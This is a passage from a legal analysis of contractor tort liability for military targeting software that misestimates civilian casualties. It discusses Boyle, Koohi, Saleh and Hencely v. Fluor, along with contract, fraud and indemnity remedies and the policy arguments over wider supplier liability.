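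*Saleh v. Titan Corporation*, a 2009 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, went further. Iraqis had sued two companies whose interpreters and interrogators worked at Abu Ghraib prison, alleging beatings, electric shocks and other abuse. The majority held that tort claims over a service contractor's wartime conduct are barred if the contractor is "integrated into combatant activities" under the military's command authority, a rule it called "battle-field preemption". Judge Merrick Garland dissented because nobody claimed that the military had authorized the abuse. He noted that sailors had fired the weapon in *Koohi*. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2011.

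### Hencely v. Fluor

On April 22, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected battlefield preemption by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a case about a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a logistics company. The military had approved his employment despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban, because it wanted contractors to hire Afghans. Fluor had to escort him and keep him in "constant view" whenever he was away from his work site.

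The Army's investigation found that Fluor had let Nayeb check out tools he did not need, which he used to build the bomb, and that he went undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him, Nayeb detonated his vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, who suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law, and the lower courts ruled that the combat setting barred his claims.

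Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision bars every tort suit connected with a war zone. Even if the government's interest in combat can override state law, he held, it does so only when the conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own, and Fluor had allegedly disobeyed the military. The ruling let the suit continue without deciding whether Fluor was negligent.

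Hencely left in place Boyle's three conditions and a 1940 decision, *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.*, which protects contractors who do exactly what the government validly authorized them to do. Congress can still protect contractors by statute, as it has for atomic weapons testing.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the Constitution gives war powers only to the federal government, so state law must not interfere with them. Fluor planned to blame the military, which would not be a defendant, so a jury might have to judge the military's decision to let a former Taliban member onto the base. Officers might have to testify, and the government might have to reveal sensitive documents or invoke its privilege to protect state secrets. Alito's concern is reasonable, but a judge can limit evidence or dismiss a particular claim without barring all such suits in advance.

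The case concerned services, not software, and it involved conduct contrary to instructions. A supplier that delivered exactly the program the military ordered would be in a very different position from Fluor. Contractors' lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), one says it "does not change anything", while another expects companies to add the cost of the new risk to their prices.

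### What remains of Koohi

Neither Thomas nor Alito mentioned Koohi. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the ruling (2026) lists the Washington court's test among those that Hencely overturned, but does not list Koohi.

A software supplier could argue that Koohi remains good law because American forces carried out the attack under military authority, so any suit over the attack challenges the military's own decision. The victims could reply that they object to the estimate, not to the decision to attack. If no official considered the flaw in the software, the flaw is hard to describe as the military's decision. The victims' argument seems closer to Thomas's reasoning. If courts accept their argument, Koohi will give equipment makers little protection beyond what Boyle already provides.

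Koohi's rule also fits bystanders less well than people inside the target. The sailors aimed at the airliner, but a commander who bombs a radar does not direct force against the families next door. A court might still reject this distinction, since Reinhardt treated intended and unintended targets alike when he dismissed the claims against the government.

American service members would have a clearer case. If software overstated a mission's chance of success and a pilot died, the pilot's family could point out that Boyle and Hencely both concerned injured Americans, to whom Koohi's rule about enemy forces doesn't apply. In *McMahon v. Presidential Airways*, a trial court refused to dismiss a suit by soldiers' survivors against a contractor that operated a military flight, and the Eleventh Circuit heard the appeal.

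### An estimate that is too low

The law is unsettled because no court has decided a suit over software that understated civilian harm. Suppose software predicts that the strike on the radar will kill two civilians, but 20 die, and the victims' families show that a careful supplier's software would have predicted about 15. If a court agrees to hear the case, the result could depend on what the government ordered and what the supplier disclosed.

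Suppose the government's contract requires the software's estimate of total deaths from 500 past strikes to be within 10% of the actual number.

| Past strikes | Actual deaths | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 450 in open country | 450 | 450 |
| 50 in besieged towns | 100 | 50 |
| All 500 | 550 | 500 |

The software passes because its total is 9% too low, although it misses half the deaths in besieged towns. The supplier would argue that it met a precise specification. The families would compare the accuracy figure to the air conditioner's cooling capacity, because both specify a result and leave the method to the supplier. If officials saw the separate results for towns and accepted them, the supplier has a strong defense, because the officials knowingly chose software with that weakness. If they saw only the total, the families have the better argument.

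**The government asked only for "a risk score".** This case is close to the air conditioner example. The supplier could have met both the contract and a state's duty of care by building a better model, so the defense would probably fail. The supplier's best reply would be that officials later reviewed and approved its detailed design. The Court held in Boyle that a design can reflect the government's judgment even if the contractor developed it. Brennan's worry that officials would rubber-stamp designs is especially serious here, because they can't find a calibration error by looking at a risk score the way they can inspect a hatch by opening it.

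**The product was a standard commercial model.** The defense would usually fail for a language model that the military buys on the same terms as any company, because the model resembles the stock helicopter. The defense may apply to parts that the military had the supplier customize. If officials specified the population table and the table caused the error, the supplier could claim the defense for the table.

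A supplier that knew its probabilities became unreliable in some circumstances, such as in besieged towns, and did not tell the government fails the third condition even if it met the other two. But the condition covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a supplier that never tested its software on besieged towns has nothing to disclose. The Court rejected a stricter rule partly because contractors that helped with a design would have risked liability unless they identified every defect.

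A specific warning about besieged towns would protect the supplier much better than a vague one, because officials who bought the software anyway would have made the kind of choice that Boyle protects. The warning would help commanders, but it would also leave victims with a claim only against the government, which is immune.

**A later update changed the model.** Officials who approved the software in March did not necessarily approve the version that produced the estimate in June. If an update made the model miss more people indoors and nobody in the government reviewed it, the supplier would struggle to meet the first condition. If the new version no longer met the specification, the supplier would also fail the second. The supplier would be safer if officials repeated the test on the new version and approved the result.

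Boyle's father also claimed that the manufacturer had badly repaired part of the flight control system. That claim failed because he could not show that the manufacturer's work, and not the Navy's, had caused the malfunction. The military might have retrained a model itself, so families suing over software would similarly need records of which version produced the estimate and who had changed it.

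If an engineer accidentally loads the wrong city's population table, the error is not a design choice, and the product resembles a helicopter with a badly made part. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that lower courts have had to consider whether Boyle covers manufacturing defects. A supplier that sends its own engineers to operate the software may also be providing a service, which would make the case more like Hencely.

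### Other obstacles in court

A supplier that can't use the contractor defense might still win. A court first has to decide which law applies. South Carolina courts normally apply the law of the place where the injury happened, so a suit there over the school in Minab could require a judge to apply Iranian law. Alito raised the same problem in Hencely, noting that Afghanistan's civil code has 2,416 articles but deals only briefly with basic tort questions. Thomas replied that American courts have long applied foreign law.

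Suppliers could also argue that judges should not review targeting decisions. Reinhardt rejected a similar argument in Koohi because a court can award damages without directing military operations. Other courts have been less willing to hear such cases. A claim about a population table might avoid this objection, but a claim that the commander should have refused the strike probably would not.

State secrets could prevent either side from proving its case. The radii used in collateral damage estimation are on a classified network, and the software's test results might be secret too. Bloomberg Law reports that CACI, one of the Abu Ghraib contractors, told an appeals court it had to defend itself "with both hands tied behind its back" because the Army had withheld evidence. The argument failed. Secrecy would probably hurt families more, because they have to prove that the software was defective.

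People suing the supplier would also have to prove that the bad estimate led to the deaths, even though a human approved the strike. The commander's recorded risk tolerance would be the best evidence, because an accurate estimate of 15 deaths would have exceeded a limit of five but not a limit of 20. The supplier could also blame the commander for not questioning the number, or the military for entering old data. But where the law makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss, a supplier that was only 20% at fault could have to pay all of it, because the military is immune from being sued.

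### Warranties, fraud and indemnity

The government can enforce its contract whether or not victims can sue. Under a warranty, it could demand a correction or a refund if the software failed to perform as promised. The standard federal terms for commercial products have long included a warranty of fitness for the purpose described in the contract but generally excluded liability for the wider consequences of defects in accepted goods. A promise of accurate casualty estimates is also hard to enforce unless someone counts the actual casualties.

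The False Claims Act covers suppliers that knowingly deceive the government to get paid, including those that recklessly disregard the truth. A supplier that removed the besieged towns from its test data and then certified that its software had passed could owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. An employee who knew could sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Suppliers are not liable under the act for honest errors, and they have a good defense if officials knew about the problem and kept paying.

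Neither remedy compensates the families. Both depend heavily on the government being willing to act, or at least not having accepted the problem. In the Saleh case, the government took no contractual action against either company. After a disastrous strike, officials may not want to prove in public that their own estimate was wrong.

Indemnity would make the government pay a supplier's legal costs or damages. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* recommends that contractors ask about indemnity under Public Law 85-804 when a contract involves unusually hazardous risks that insurance can't cover. Indemnity could ensure that a small company can pay victims, but a supplier has less reason to prevent errors if it never pays for them. The government could preserve some of that incentive by making the supplier pay the first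 part of any award and refusing to cover errors the supplier concealed.

### Whether suppliers should face more lawsuits

The best argument for wider liability is that suppliers know more about their models than anyone else and can test them before people die. A company that might have to pay for a hidden flaw has a reason to look for it. Wider liability would also compensate some families who now have no right to payment. In 2008, the Pentagon rejected a request for language that would shield contractors from tort suits, saying it did not want to shift losses to "innocent third parties".

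Opponents reply that the public would end up paying. If a supplier expects $20 million in claims over the life of a contract, it will try to add about that much to its price. Supporters could answer that the price of software should include the harm it causes, but the government would then pay indirectly for combat losses that Congress chose not to cover. Good suppliers might also stop selling to the military, and officers might spend time testifying about past strikes while they are still fighting.

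Liability could also distort the estimates. Families will sue over estimates that were too low, but hardly anyone will sue because an inflated estimate led a commander to cancel a justified strike. A cautious supplier might therefore report six expected deaths when its best estimate is two. Commanders would then refuse some strikes unnecessarily, or learn to divide every figure by three and badly underestimate the deaths when the software was right.

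A rule that punished concealment would create less of this pressure than one that punished every low estimate. Boyle's third condition already punishes concealment in part, but it favors suppliers that avoid looking for problems. Congress could remove that advantage by limiting the defense to suppliers that complete agreed tests, including some in the conditions where the military expects to fight, and give the government all the results.
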